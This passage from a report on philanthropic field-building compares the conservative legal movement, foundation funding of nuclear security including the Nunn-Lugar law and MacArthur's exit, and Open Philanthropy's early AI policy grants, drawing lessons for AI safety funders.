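Conservatives began by copying the liberals' public-interest law firms, which take cases to change the law. In the 1970s businesspeople set up regional versions, such as the Pacific Legal Foundation in the west. These firms mostly filed amicus briefs, in which an outsider offers the court an opinion on a case, and rarely ran cases of their own.

The law firms' patrons were a bigger problem. Many companies like regulation that holds back their competitors, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Rise of Libertarian and Conservative Public Interest Law* explains that the firms sometimes dropped promising cases because a backer would have lost money. One firm, Mountain States, did challenge government-created monopolies. Teles (2009) recalled in *Response* that its most important funder, the brewer Joe Coors, then quit its board.

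In 1980 the lawyer Michael Horowitz wrote a scathing report on these firms for the Scaife Foundation, another conservative funder. He wanted the movement to depend less on business, organise by issue instead of by region, and move most of its work to Washington. He also thought it should compete for idealistic students at the universities and stop paying for things that were easy to count but achieved little, such as amicus briefs. His point about business applies to AI policy because many of the field's likely future donors hold their wealth in AI companies.

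The report circulated widely among conservative donors, and many of them changed course, though it took about ten years. The Center for Individual Rights opened in 1989 and the Institute for Justice in 1991. Both kept their distance from business and brought their own cases. The Institute represented African-American hairdressers and taxi drivers whom licensing rules kept out of work, which made it hard to dismiss as a front for big companies. In 1995 the Center persuaded the Supreme Court that a public university could not exclude religious groups when it handed out student funds. Donors had spent millions of dollars on the first firms, but none of those firms had come close to the new ones' record of important cases.

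### Law and economics

A second branch of the movement, *law and economics*, went much better from the start. It uses economic theory to work out what legal rules do, for example whether making manufacturers pay for accidents leads to safer products. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Its leading organiser was Henry Manne, a law professor whom U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2014) calls the real star of Teles's book. Manne ran economics seminars lasting several weeks, first for law professors and then for federal judges. He also founded the first law-school centre for the subject and moved it from university to university. He eventually became dean of George Mason University's law school, where he built the curriculum around law and economics.

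Teles thinks the seminars did more to remove a stigma from the field than to convert people, and that its ideas could then compete on their merits. Most lawyers had regarded the field as slightly disreputable. Once federal judges were giving up weeks of their time to study it, other lawyers could see that respectable people took it seriously. Professors who had spent time with economists also found them less forbidding.

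The John M. Olin Foundation was the largest funder. Olin, who made his fortune in chemicals and ammunition, was a trustee of Cornell University in 1969 when armed students occupied a building there. He decided to devote his foundation to defending free enterprise. Its staff learned about law and economics from Manne, and from the early 1980s they paid for programmes at the most prestigious law schools. Blenkinsopp's *Law School Gets $10 Million Gift* dates Olin's support for the Harvard centre to 1985. Eight more universities, including Stanford and Columbia, accepted Olin programmes between 1986 and 1989, partly to avoid falling behind the others.

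This cost surprisingly little. *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System*, published by Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors sympathetic to Olin's aims, reports that the foundation spent more than $68 million on law and economics between 1977 and 2002. Muehlhauser counts at least $4.45 million from Olin and other conservative foundations between 1985 and 1989, when the subject spread through the leading schools. The count may well be incomplete, but it suggests that most of the money came after the breakthrough. The field probably had too few people in its early years to absorb much more.

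### The Federalist Society

In 1982 the Olin Foundation helped pay for a conference of law students and professors that led to the Federalist Society, now the main association of conservative and libertarian lawyers. John Miller, who wrote a history of the foundation, suggested in National Review (2005) that this might have been its most important grant.

The Federalist Society only organises debates and introduces people to each other. It takes no positions and endorses no candidates. In the 1980s its debates gave isolated conservative students practice in arguing with liberals, and the Reagan administration could use membership to judge whom it could safely hire. Staying neutral also kept the members together. They disagreed bitterly when George W. Bush nominated Harriet Miers to the Supreme Court in 2005, but the society itself took no position on her nomination.

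The table shows how long some of the movement's results took. The dates come from the sources above and from Philanthropy Roundtable's *Linking Law and Economics*, City Journal's *Unfinished Legal Business* and Nonprofit Quarterly's *The Patience of Conservative Philanthropy and Our Federal Court System*.

| Starting point | Later result | Payoff time |
|---|---|---|
| Olin starts funding law and economics, 1977 | Olin Fellows become Supreme Court clerks in most years from 1985 | 8 years |
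| The same | 40 per cent of federal judges have attended Manne's seminars by 1990 | 13 years |
| Horowitz's report, 1980 | The Center for Individual Rights wins in the Supreme Court, 1995 | 15 years |
| Federalist Society conference, 1982 | Conservative lawyers' protests lead Bush to replace Miers with Samuel Alito, 2005 | 23 years |
| The same | The Trump administration uses the society's list of possible judges, from 2017 | About 35 years |

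The first two results are about access. A clerk is a young lawyer who assists a judge for about a year, and a judge can attend a seminar without changing her mind. The movement most wanted power over appointments, which took more than twenty years to gain.

People who have studied the movement disagree about how much it achieved. Teles called law and economics the most successful intellectual movement in American law in the previous thirty years. Another review of his book, *What Consequences Do Ideas Have?*, ranks law and economics as the least important of the conservative movement's three parts, behind the law firms and the Federalist Society. Both judgements could be right, because the field succeeded more as scholarship than as a conservative cause. Moderate liberals came to dominate it as it became respectable, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Influence of the Olin Programs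 in Law and Economics*.

Teles wrote in 2009 that conservatives had achieved strikingly little where liberal programmes were most deeply embedded, as with Social Security and environmental law. A reviewer praised him for using "rise" rather than "triumph" in his book's title. By the end of 2020, Republican presidents had appointed six of the nine Supreme Court justices, three of them during Trump's first term. A funder who had evaluated the work after thirty years would have badly underestimated its eventual influence.

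### Betting on people

In Teles's account, the funders backed many different people, saw which of them did well, and gave those people more money, an approach he calls "spread betting". Liberals who tried to copy the conservatives' success often assumed that it had followed a detailed master plan, which Teles calls the "myth of diabolical competence". The funders rarely designed programmes themselves. Even when Olin pushed for a centre at Harvard to counter left-wing legal theorists, it was responding to worried professors there and repeating something that had worked elsewhere. Teles thinks a foundation's staff can judge whether a person is a good bet, but can't plan a whole field from an office in New York.

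The funders also relied more on their own judgement of grantees than on measured results, which was easier because the same people stayed for so long. William Simon, a former Treasury Secretary, was president of the Olin Foundation from 1977 until he died in 2000, and James Piereson ran its daily work from 1985 until it closed. DARPA's leadership changed far more often during Strategic Computing.

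This kind of trust can protect groups that are failing. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, interviewed Teles in June 2013 and the writer Matt Stoller two months later. Stoller objected that people use talk of long-term achievement to hide short-term failure, and said that any competent political infrastructure should have some effect at once (Open Philanthropy, 2013). The regional law firms could also have asked for patience, and they would not have deserved it. Horowitz's report let the funders judge whether a firm deserved patience. He looked at whether the firms were attracting good young lawyers and setting their own agenda, both of which a funder can check within a few years.

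### Why Olin closed

John Olin told his trustees to spend all the money within about 25 years of his death. He never wrote this into a formal clause, but the trustees treated it as binding after he died in 1982 (Meg Sommerfeld, 2001, *‘National Review’: Sunset for Olin Fund*).

Olin's main reason was fear that his foundation would drift from his intentions. In 1977 Henry Ford II had resigned from the board of the Ford Foundation, complaining that its staff showed little interest in the private enterprise that had created its wealth. Olin thought that if this could happen with a Ford on the board, it would certainly happen to his own foundation. He also wanted to influence the economic thinking of his own time, and saw little point in saving money for later problems if nobody dealt with the present ones.

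Piereson gives the figures in Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Insider's Guide to Spend Down*. Olin left the foundation about $50 million. Its assets grew to $105 million by 1986, fell to $40 million by 1993 because the trustees spent so fast, and rose by $100 million when Olin's widow died. Around 2001 the foundation was giving away about $20 million a year, roughly 20 per cent of its assets. Cook and Corlouer's model recommends spending at that rate mostly for funders who expect AGI soon. Philanthropy Roundtable's *How spend-down can work for ideological giving* estimates that a permanent foundation of Olin's size would have spent about a third as much.

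Delaying grants would have earned the foundation unusually high returns. Piereson recalled 12 to 18 per cent a year during the stock market's long rise from 1982 to 2000. At 12 per cent, the first $50 million would have grown to about $385 million by 2000 if the trustees had left it invested. That is probably more than the foundation ever gave away, since the Washington Examiner's *Money at Work* puts its total grants since the mid-1970s at not much over $300 million.

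Even so, the trustees were probably right to spend. Teles told the writer Michael Hartmann that philanthropy often matters most when a movement is starting, and much less once its organisations are established. A donor arriving in 2000 with $385 million could not have paid for the 1982 conference or put economists into law schools before the posts were filled. Any plan to save AI safety money until the field is larger has the same problem.

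The closure had drawbacks. Sommerfeld quoted a prediction that it would leave "a big black hole" in conservative philanthropy, and some of the foundation's friends compared it to suicide. Piereson acknowledged the practical difficulties. A new programme can take five or ten years to mature, so the foundation became reluctant to start any in its last years. Grantees who depended on it needed believable warnings, staff had reason to leave early, and there was a constant temptation to make large "windfall" gifts just to get rid of the money. The trustees put everything into bonds so that they could keep their promises even if the stock market fell.

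Olin made larger final gifts to a few organisations, to support them for three to five years while they looked for other donors. Harvard Law School got $10 million in 2003. Olin gave no endowments like the one that has kept AI100 going, and Piereson still worried that conservatives could quickly lose what they had gained if nobody took over. Other donors did appear. Fortune's *Law and Economics 2.0* (2008) reported that the Kauffman Foundation put $10 million into research on law and economic growth in 2008, including grants to eight leading law schools.

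By then universities were paying many of the professors, and the Federalist Society had thousands of members. A foundation that closed in 1990 would have taken a much bigger risk. Closing also did nothing to keep the grantees loyal to Olin's views, as the moderate liberals in law and economics show.

### Muehlhauser's comparison

Muehlhauser chose his cases in mid-2016 based on how closely each field had resembled the young field of AI risk and whether good histories of it existed. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the others quickly, spending less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement. He concluded that funders have already tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as fellowships, conferences, professorships and research centres, and that these often work. He also found that fields differ greatly in who funds them and in how much deliberate effort contributed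 to their growth. American environmentalism, for instance, grew mostly through small donors and volunteers.

The history of bioethics supports Kingdon's advice to have proposals ready. From the late 1960s through the 1970s, funders spent an estimated $10 to $20 million on research centres and scholars who studied the ethics of medicine, a subject that doctors' associations had neglected. When government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, these scholars were available and shaped early laws and rulings.

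#### Molecular nanotechnology

Preparing early did not help the founders of molecular nanotechnology. From the mid-1980s the engineer Eric Drexler promoted the idea of tiny machines that would build almost anything by placing atoms precisely. This attracted a good deal of press coverage, which probably helped make politicians want to support nanotechnology. But when the US government set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative, which Muehlhauser dates to 2003 and credits to President George W. Bush, the organisers largely excluded Drexler and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. Most of what people now call nanotechnology is this kind of work.

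Muehlhauser thought Drexler and his allies may have erred by seeking a popular audience before they had done much technical work, and by being dismissive of the chemists whose help they needed. Chemists resented the attention the group received and worked to keep them out. But Muehlhauser was very unsure how much this mattered, because the machines Drexler proposed may be infeasible, in which case officials were right to fund something else.

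Manne, by contrast, had invited sceptical professors and judges to his seminars and taught them something useful. If a scare about AI produces a large public research budget, officials will probably give most of it to respected people in established fields such as computer security. AI safety researchers who have spent years working with those people are more likely to get a share and have some say in how the rest is spent.

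### How far the comparison holds

Historians write more about movements that succeeded, so anyone who looks for cases with good sources will find too many successes. Muehlhauser included two fields that barely grew, nanotechnology and cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. But to know how often thirty years of funding succeeds, we would also need to count the foundations that backed an idea for that long and achieved nothing. The regional law firms help a little, because they failed despite having the same aims and the same kind of donors as the successes.

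Conservatives could also work through existing institutions. Law schools had posts to fill, and a friendly president could appoint judges for life. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that Teles's book has little on Ronald Reagan's appointment of leading law-and-economics scholars, such as Richard Posner, to the federal appeals courts. Without those appointments, the same grants might have produced little more than a lively academic subject. AI policy has no profession comparable to law, and many of its experts work in agencies that a new government can reorganise. It also has no political party committed to hiring its graduates.

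Muehlhauser raises a related doubt about free-market economics, which he says spread largely because of the wealthy people and companies that stood to gain from it. Teles thinks people exaggerate how much money is behind conservative causes. Among the hundred largest American foundations, he found only one, ranked 83rd, that actively supported the movement's network of policy and academic organisations. The doubt seems more serious for AI policy, since the companies with the most money would have to pay the costs of regulation.

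The biggest difference from AI policy is that the conservative legal movement had no deadline. Its funders could lose most of the 1970s to badly designed law firms, wait another decade for better ones, and still have a chance to shape the Supreme Court. If a foundation started a similar effort for AI in 2027 and it went equally well, the table's payoff times suggest that its fellows would hold junior posts beside senior decision-makers by about 2035, its courses would have reached a large share of those decision-makers by about 2040, and it would gain real influence over appointments around 2050. Ord's median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, so only the first of these results is more likely than not to come before it. A funder who accepts that forecast should design the fellowship so that its graduates are useful in their first junior job.

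## Nuclear security: prepared research in 1991 and a funder's exit in the 2020s

American foundations have also paid for decades of research on nuclear weapons, mostly at universities and Washington think tanks. In November 1991, some of that research helped get a major law through Congress in under a month. Thirty years later, the field's largest private funder decided to leave because it no longer expected to meet its goals in time.

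### What foundations had paid for by 1991

In 1983, when US-Soviet relations were very bad, the Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, started a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012), it paid for research on arms control, contacts between American and Soviet experts, and conferences where members of Congress met specialists. The MacArthur Foundation funded similar work. The historian Benjamin Soskis, who collected the main accounts of this period in *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013), notes that MacArthur made seven grants to the Brookings Institution, a think tank, between 1984 and 1989. The last was for $5 million over five years.

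These programmes began as attempts to prevent war between the superpowers, and few people in 1983 expected the Soviet Union to break up. But by 1991 the programmes had supported a group of researchers who understood how the Soviet military controlled its weapons. One of them was Ashton Carter, who ran a centre for science and international affairs at Harvard and had worked on control of nuclear weapons at the Pentagon a decade earlier. The researchers also knew the right politicians. *Case study traits of contributors to a significant policy* reports that Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, already belonged to a Carnegie committee on the spread of nuclear weapons.

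Carter's team wrote *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study of what might happen to some 27,000 nuclear weapons if the Soviet state broke up. It recommended that the United States pay to help secure them. Accounts differ on how early this work began. In an article for the Commonwealth Club, Gloria Duffy, who later negotiated the programme's agreements for the Pentagon, dates the idea to 1990 and 1991. *Case study traits of contributors to a significant policy* places the report after the failed Soviet coup of August 1991, which would have left about three months to write it. If so, Carnegie had mainly prepared people who could write such a study quickly, rather than the study itself.

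### From the coup to the law

| Date in 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Hardliners fail to overthrow the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Nunn meets him days later and gets evasive answers about who controlled the nuclear weapons during the coup. |
| Late October | A Soviet deputy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, asks a group of senators for help with storing and dismantling weapons. |
| 13 November | Nunn and Representative Les Aspin withdraw a plan for aid to the Soviet Union after strong opposition in Congress. |
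| 19 November | Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brings Carter and two colleagues to brief Nunn and Lugar. Carter stays behind with three Senate aides to draft a bill. |
| 21 November | Carter repeats his briefing at a breakfast for 16 senators. |
| 25 November | The Senate passes the Nunn-Lugar amendment by 86 votes to 8. |
| 12 December | President George H. W. Bush signs it. |
| 25 December | Gorbachev resigns, and the Soviet flag comes down over the Kremlin. |

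The people involved remember some of these dates differently. In a 1995 speech, Nunn said the first plan was withdrawn in late September, which would make the Senate's change of mind less sudden. The date in the table comes from a National Defense University case study that Soskis quotes, and it fits the other accounts better.

The Senate voted to let the Pentagon spend $500 million from its existing budget on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. The Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act*, a critique of the programme, puts the first year's amount at $400 million. By December 2009, according to Lugar's figures, the programme had dismantled or eliminated 7,514 warheads and 768 intercontinental missiles. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up all their nuclear weapons, partly because of the programme.

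### How much the preparation mattered

Nunn said in 1995 that Carter's report had had "an astounding effect". He had reason to be generous, because he was speaking at a forum that Jane Wales, who had worked on Carnegie's programme, had helped to organise. Carter was just as generous at an anniversary event, where he credited the senators' insight and political courage and didn't mention his own study (Carter, 2012, *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Carter at the Cooperative Threat Reduction Symposium*).

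The same Congress turned against one proposal and passed a similar one twelve days later, so the two can be roughly compared. Soskis likens the failed plan to a scientific control, but more than Carter's briefing changed in those twelve days. Lugar, who Nunn thought had tremendous influence with Republicans, had joined. The new bill concentrated on weapons, whereas the old one had also offered humanitarian aid and housing for discharged Soviet officers, which many in Congress saw as charity for an enemy. Some opponents of the first plan had also objected, fairly in Nunn's view, that it had not been in either chamber's original bill. Carter and his Stanford colleague William Perry later admitted that some senators at the breakfast had reasons for their support other than the danger, and wrote of "horse trading".

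Nunn would probably have tried again even without the study. He had worried about the security of nuclear weapons since 1975, when a guard at an American base in Germany told him how badly his unit was protecting them. His staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter briefed him. Soskis concludes that a similar law might have passed anyway, but almost certainly later. Congress was about to go home for the year, so that would have meant 1992 at the earliest.

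A delay of a few months might not have done much harm, though, because the Pentagon was slow to spend the money. Nunn said this was because the Bush administration had not proposed the programme and was unenthusiastic about it, officials had to cut other defence programmes to pay for it, and the new states were too disorganised to make hard decisions. But he believed that the promise of money made Russian officials pay more attention to their weapons before any of the money arrived.

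The crisis and the two senators therefore seem to have mattered more than the study, which probably saved some months and gave the senators better arguments. A former member of Carter's centre gave a similar account to the political scientist Sara Kutchesfahani, whom Soskis quotes. In this account, without the research Congress might not have known what to put in a law, the researchers could never have passed one themselves, and the two sides might not have connected if they hadn't already known each other.

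Carnegie's preparation may have been more valuable after the vote. In March 1992 Carnegie helped pay for a trip to Russia and Ukraine by Nunn, Lugar, two other senators, Carter, Perry and Hamburg. The senators then got Congress to add several parts of the failed plan, such as housing for officers. Perry later became secretary of defence, with Carter as the assistant secretary in charge of making the programme work. Carter says in the Department of Defense's *Remarks at the 25th Anniversary of the Cooperative Threat Reduction* that Laura Holgate, who had managed the Harvard study, later ran the programme, and that Wales helped coordinate it from the White House.

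Carnegie's grantees were running a government programme about ten years after the first grants, faster than the fifteen years the doctoral programme would need. This was mainly because Carnegie backed people who already had careers, such as Carter, who had worked at the Pentagon before Carnegie's programme existed.

### Why MacArthur left

By the mid-2010s the field depended on very few donors. N Square's *AFTER EIGHT* lists MacArthur, Carnegie, the Hewlett Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and the Ploughshares Fund among the largest American funders of peace and security work. Hewlett had already ended its nuclear programme, making its last grants in 2014, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015).

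The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* reports that the foundation had given $460 million for nuclear security over three decades. In 2015 the foundation replaced this open-ended support with a "Big Bet", a programme with ambitious goals and a time limit. It wanted a more stable system of international nuclear agreements by 2025. By 2030, it wanted countries to have negotiated an end to the production and stockpiling of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials for nuclear bombs. From October 2014 to June 2020 the foundation made 228 grants worth $100.8 million.

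MacArthur estimated that it supplied about 45 per cent of philanthropic funding for civil society groups working on nuclear issues. Public figures suggest a somewhat lower share for most of the period. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* lists yearly totals from a database of foundation grants, which average $57 million for 2016 to 2020. MacArthur's grants averaged nearly $18 million a year, or about 31 per cent of that. But total funding had fallen to an average of about $42 million in 2019 and 2020, and $18 million would be 42 per cent of that, close to MacArthur's estimate. Some of the fall may be due to incomplete records for recent years.

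#### The evaluation

MacArthur hired the consultancy ORS Impact to assess the Big Bet. *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) found that grantees had built up a "deep reservoir" of credible proposals and had used opportunities when they arose, such as by helping to close a plutonium facility in South Carolina. But the international agreements they wanted to strengthen were collapsing. The United States had left the nuclear deal with Iran and two arms control treaties under President Trump. Gienapp and colleagues therefore judged most of the gains "palliative", meaning they slowed a decline without reversing it, and saw no clear path to the goals for 2025 and 2030.

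The evaluators did not recommend leaving the field, and listed several opportunities for further work. The MacArthur Foundation describes the evaluation as one of several inputs to its decision and warns that treating it as a verdict on the whole field would be a misuse. In early 2021 the foundation announced that it would wind down its nuclear funding. Its stated reason, in *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*, was that it would not meet its goals in the time available. It also said that Big Bets are time-limited by design, although a later evaluation states that the programme ended earlier than planned.

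A deadline was a poor way to judge this kind of work. Carnegie's programme would probably have failed a similar test in 1990, when it had produced studies and good relationships but nothing like the Nunn-Lugar law. In Kingdon's model, a field with ready proposals and no political support may only need a policy window to open, but a field that will never achieve anything can look much the same. Horowitz's questions about the conservative law firms would have been a better test, and the nuclear field might not have passed all of them. The later evaluation found that the same people had led the field for decades and that newcomers struggled to establish themselves.

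### The effect on the field

The MacArthur Foundation spent about $30 million on a three-year "capstone" before it left nuclear security. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) covers nearly $26 million of this and rates the results on a four-point scale.

| Aim | Grants | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Support the field's main organisations | $12.8 million to 10 grantees | Good |
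| Bring in new people and organisations | $5.5 million to 13 grantees | Mixed |
| Challenge the theory that nuclear weapons prevent war through fear of retaliation | $4.3 million to 5 grantees | Some |
| Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power | $3.1 million to 5 grantees | Some |

The money for established organisations gave them time. Nearly half found at least some replacement funding, but most still worried about whether they could carry on as before. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which MacArthur had supported for more than two decades, appealed to its other supporters within months of the announcement. Its director wrote to them "with considerable urgency" (Tierney, 2021, *‘A big blow’*).

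In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, Michael Krepon wrote that people like him could not have had careers in arms control without funders such as MacArthur and Carnegie. People starting out in the field seem to have suffered most from MacArthur's exit. A few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, because money was short and working conditions were poor. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that the capstone was recruiting people into a field that was losing the jobs they would need next. A funder that plans to leave within three years should probably not recruit newcomers unless someone else has agreed to employ them.

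The MacArthur Foundation kept to its plan to leave the field and made its last nuclear grants in August 2022, even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine six months earlier had revived public fear of nuclear war. Some donors from the effective altruism movement were considering nuclear work, but the movement lost its largest source of new money when FTX collapsed that November.

No foundation of similar size appears to have taken MacArthur's place. MacArthur closed four large programmes within a few years, and Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding* reported in 2024 that nuclear grantees were having the most trouble. By 2026 a new coalition of donors was calling its work "nuclear philanthropy", but its purpose is to expand nuclear energy (The Rockefeller Foundation, 2026). Ploughshares, one of the field's older funders, is still active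 and asking the public for year-end gifts (*Forty-five years of building a safer world*, 2026). Nobody seems to have published a reliable funding total for 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains. In August 2026 MacArthur announced in *Increasing Our Charitable Giving Through 2028* that it would give more, and one of its current Big Bets is called AI Opportunity.

### Lessons for AI policy

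AI policy groups could copy Carnegie's meetings fairly cheaply. Carter could help draft a bill on the day of his briefing because he and the senators had met often when there was no bill to discuss. The meetings also included members of both parties, which proved essential when Nunn's first plan failed and he needed a Republican partner.

AI safety also depends on a few large donors, so one foundation's change of strategy could do similar damage. Funders can reduce the risk by giving several years' notice and staggering the end dates of their grants. MacArthur's staff concluded that a foundation should start with a concrete exit plan and coordinate with the funders that remain.

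But Congress had an easier task in 1991 than it would have with most AI laws. The weapons belonged to a government, Soviet officials were asking for help, and the Pentagon already had a budget and responsibility for nuclear threats. The law didn't restrict American companies. Most proposals to regulate AI would restrict the companies that own the technology, and those companies can lobby against them. The closest AI equivalent to Nunn-Lugar might be a bill that pays for better protection against cyberattacks or a government institute that tests AI models.

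Nuclear technology also changed slowly enough for expertise to last. What Carter learned at the Pentagon around 1980 was still useful for understanding the Soviet arsenal in 1991. Someone who studied AI in 2016 and then left the field would have to relearn most of it in 2026. The foundation with one project to fund should therefore be wary of paying for a finished report that will sit unused until a crisis. It would do better to pay a few people to keep revising a proposal and meeting the legislators who might need it. If their funding stopped for three years, they would have a lot to catch up on before they could help again.

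## Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund before the boom

Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, very few donors gave large sums to AI safety, and two of the largest worked in different ways. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It made the risks of advanced AI a major focus in 2015, and many of its larger grants covered three or five years. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022, approved many of its grants within three days, and lasted less than nine months.

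### Open Philanthropy's early grants

The table shows some of Open Philanthropy's AI grants from this period. The figures come from Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, *OpenAI general support* (2017) and *Georgetown University*, and from Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*.

| Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
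| Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford | March 2017 | $2 million |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30 million over three years |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group | October 2017 | $3.75 million over three years |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | January 2019 | $55 million over five years |
| The same | January 2021 | $8 million |
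| The same | August 2021 | $38.9 million over three years |

In 2017 Open Philanthropy wrote that it found it very hard to predict or plan ten or more years ahead. It therefore prioritized building a field that could react to many possible futures over any particular line of research. Its grants might take years to produce results, but they didn't depend on a forecast of what AI would look like by then.

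The two research groups changed more than a donor in 2017 would have expected. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024 after a long conflict with its university, Oxford. Its AI policy researchers had already left to form their own organisation in 2021, so the policy work that donors had funded continued after the institute closed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave up most of its technical work for public advocacy.

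### The Georgetown centre

Luke Muehlhauser, who had studied how young fields grow, investigated Open Philanthropy's next large grant. His *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019) announced the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which would advise the US government on technology and national security, starting with AI.

Open Philanthropy expected that if AI kept improving quickly, people would demand government action more often. In 2019 it couldn't say what the right action would be, so it wanted officials to have good advisers when they had to decide. It also thought that national security officials cared too much about staying ahead technologically and too little about accidents and arms races, which a technological lead does not prevent.

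CSET's first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the research agency of the US intelligence services. Five of the eight founding staff Open Philanthropy listed, including Matheny, had worked in intelligence, defence or national security. Open Philanthropy was backing people whom officials already trusted, as the Carnegie Corporation had done with Ashton Carter.

CSET grew quickly, and by the time it announced its August 2021 grant it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports. The three grants in the table add up to $101.9 million. A second funder, the Hewlett Foundation, gave $2 million over two years for work on AI and cybersecurity (*Georgetown University*), about 2 per cent of that total.

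In 2019 Open Philanthropy listed several risks of funding the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's advice might be premature because nobody understood advanced AI well enough, and the attention it drew to AI might lead to harmful early regulation. Open Philanthropy would also have to reconsider its support if CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, left. He left for the White House in March 2021. Five months later Open Philanthropy gave the centre another $38.9 million under a new director, Dewey Murdick, who had been there from the start. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme had fared much worse after losing its founders.

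#### What was ready by 2023

When ChatGPT made AI urgent for politicians, several people from CSET already held influential posts. Matheny had become president of RAND, a much larger think tank. Ben Buchanan, one of CSET's founding staff, was the White House's special adviser on AI and helped write President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Saif Khan, who had written CSET's studies of the chip industry, had joined the National Security Council staff before the export controls of October 2022.

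CSET had therefore placed people in government within about two years and may have influenced a major policy within four. It is hard to say how much credit CSET deserves, because an administration worried about China would probably have restricted chips anyway. The chip controls were also meant to keep the United States ahead, and Open Philanthropy had made the grant partly because it worried that officials were too focused on that goal. Because it was paying for independent advice, it couldn't choose which parts officials would use.

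#### Complaints about influence

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, had worked at CSET. Critics complained that a billionaire's worries about distant catastrophes were drawing attention away from present harms such as bias, and that licensing advanced AI would benefit the largest companies. Two months later Politico described RAND's part in drafting the executive order. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year.

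The critics were right that Open Philanthropy wanted influence. It had said publicly that CSET would prepare people for "key roles within the policy community". Private donors had paid for science fellows in Congress for decades, so this was not unusual. The more serious problem is that so much of the funding came from one source. If one foundation pays for a university centre, a fellowship and much of a larger think tank's AI work, a senator may hear similar advice from all three and think that several independent experts agree. A second large donor with different opinions would have reduced this risk, but Hewlett's grant was far too small to do so.

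### A seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million when OpenAI was a nonprofit little more than a year old. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with a larger proposal. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from OpenAI's use of the money.

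Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, the groups building it would probably matter far more than groups that only studied its risks, and OpenAI seemed likely to be one of the builders. A seat on OpenAI's board would also help Open Philanthropy understand the industry and react to events. It was usually reluctant to provide too much of one organisation's budget, but OpenAI had other large donors.

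Hoffman, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, objected that Open Philanthropy had made its largest grant ever "to buy a seat". He thought OpenAI diverted attention and money from the problem of controlling superintelligence, and would make it harder for groups working on that problem to raise money. His prediction about fundraising has been wrong so far. AI safety groups now raise far more than they did in 2017, partly because OpenAI's products alarmed people.

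Open Philanthropy also had a conflict of interest, which it disclosed. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Readers could give the decision less weight because of these ties, but they couldn't tell from the disclosure whether Open Philanthropy would have made the same grant to strangers.

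Open Philanthropy was clearly right about OpenAI's importance, but its influence over the company faded. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, more than thirty times what Open Philanthropy had given. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after the Amodeis left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Helen Toner, a founding member of CSET who had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff and investors forced his return within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

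Cook and Corlouer guessed that influence over AI developers halves every 2.8 years without new spending. At that rate, about a fifth of the influence Open Philanthropy bought with its March 2017 grant would have remained by November 2023, and if anything that estimate looks too high. The grant may still have been worthwhile if Karnofsky improved OpenAI's early safety work or if Open Philanthropy learned enough about the industry to make better grants elsewhere. Open Philanthropy planned a thorough review after three years to decide whether the partnership had changed anything, but it doesn't seem to have published one.

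CSET looks like the better long-range investment of the two. Its staff took what they had learned to their next jobs, whereas an OpenAI director lost her power when the company's other stakeholders turned against her. But it would be unfair to judge the OpenAI grant only by whether it worked, because Open Philanthropy described its approach as accepting a small chance of a very large impact, and most grants of that kind should be expected to fail.

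### The Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the main funder of the FTX Foundation, according to Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*. The foundation launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*.

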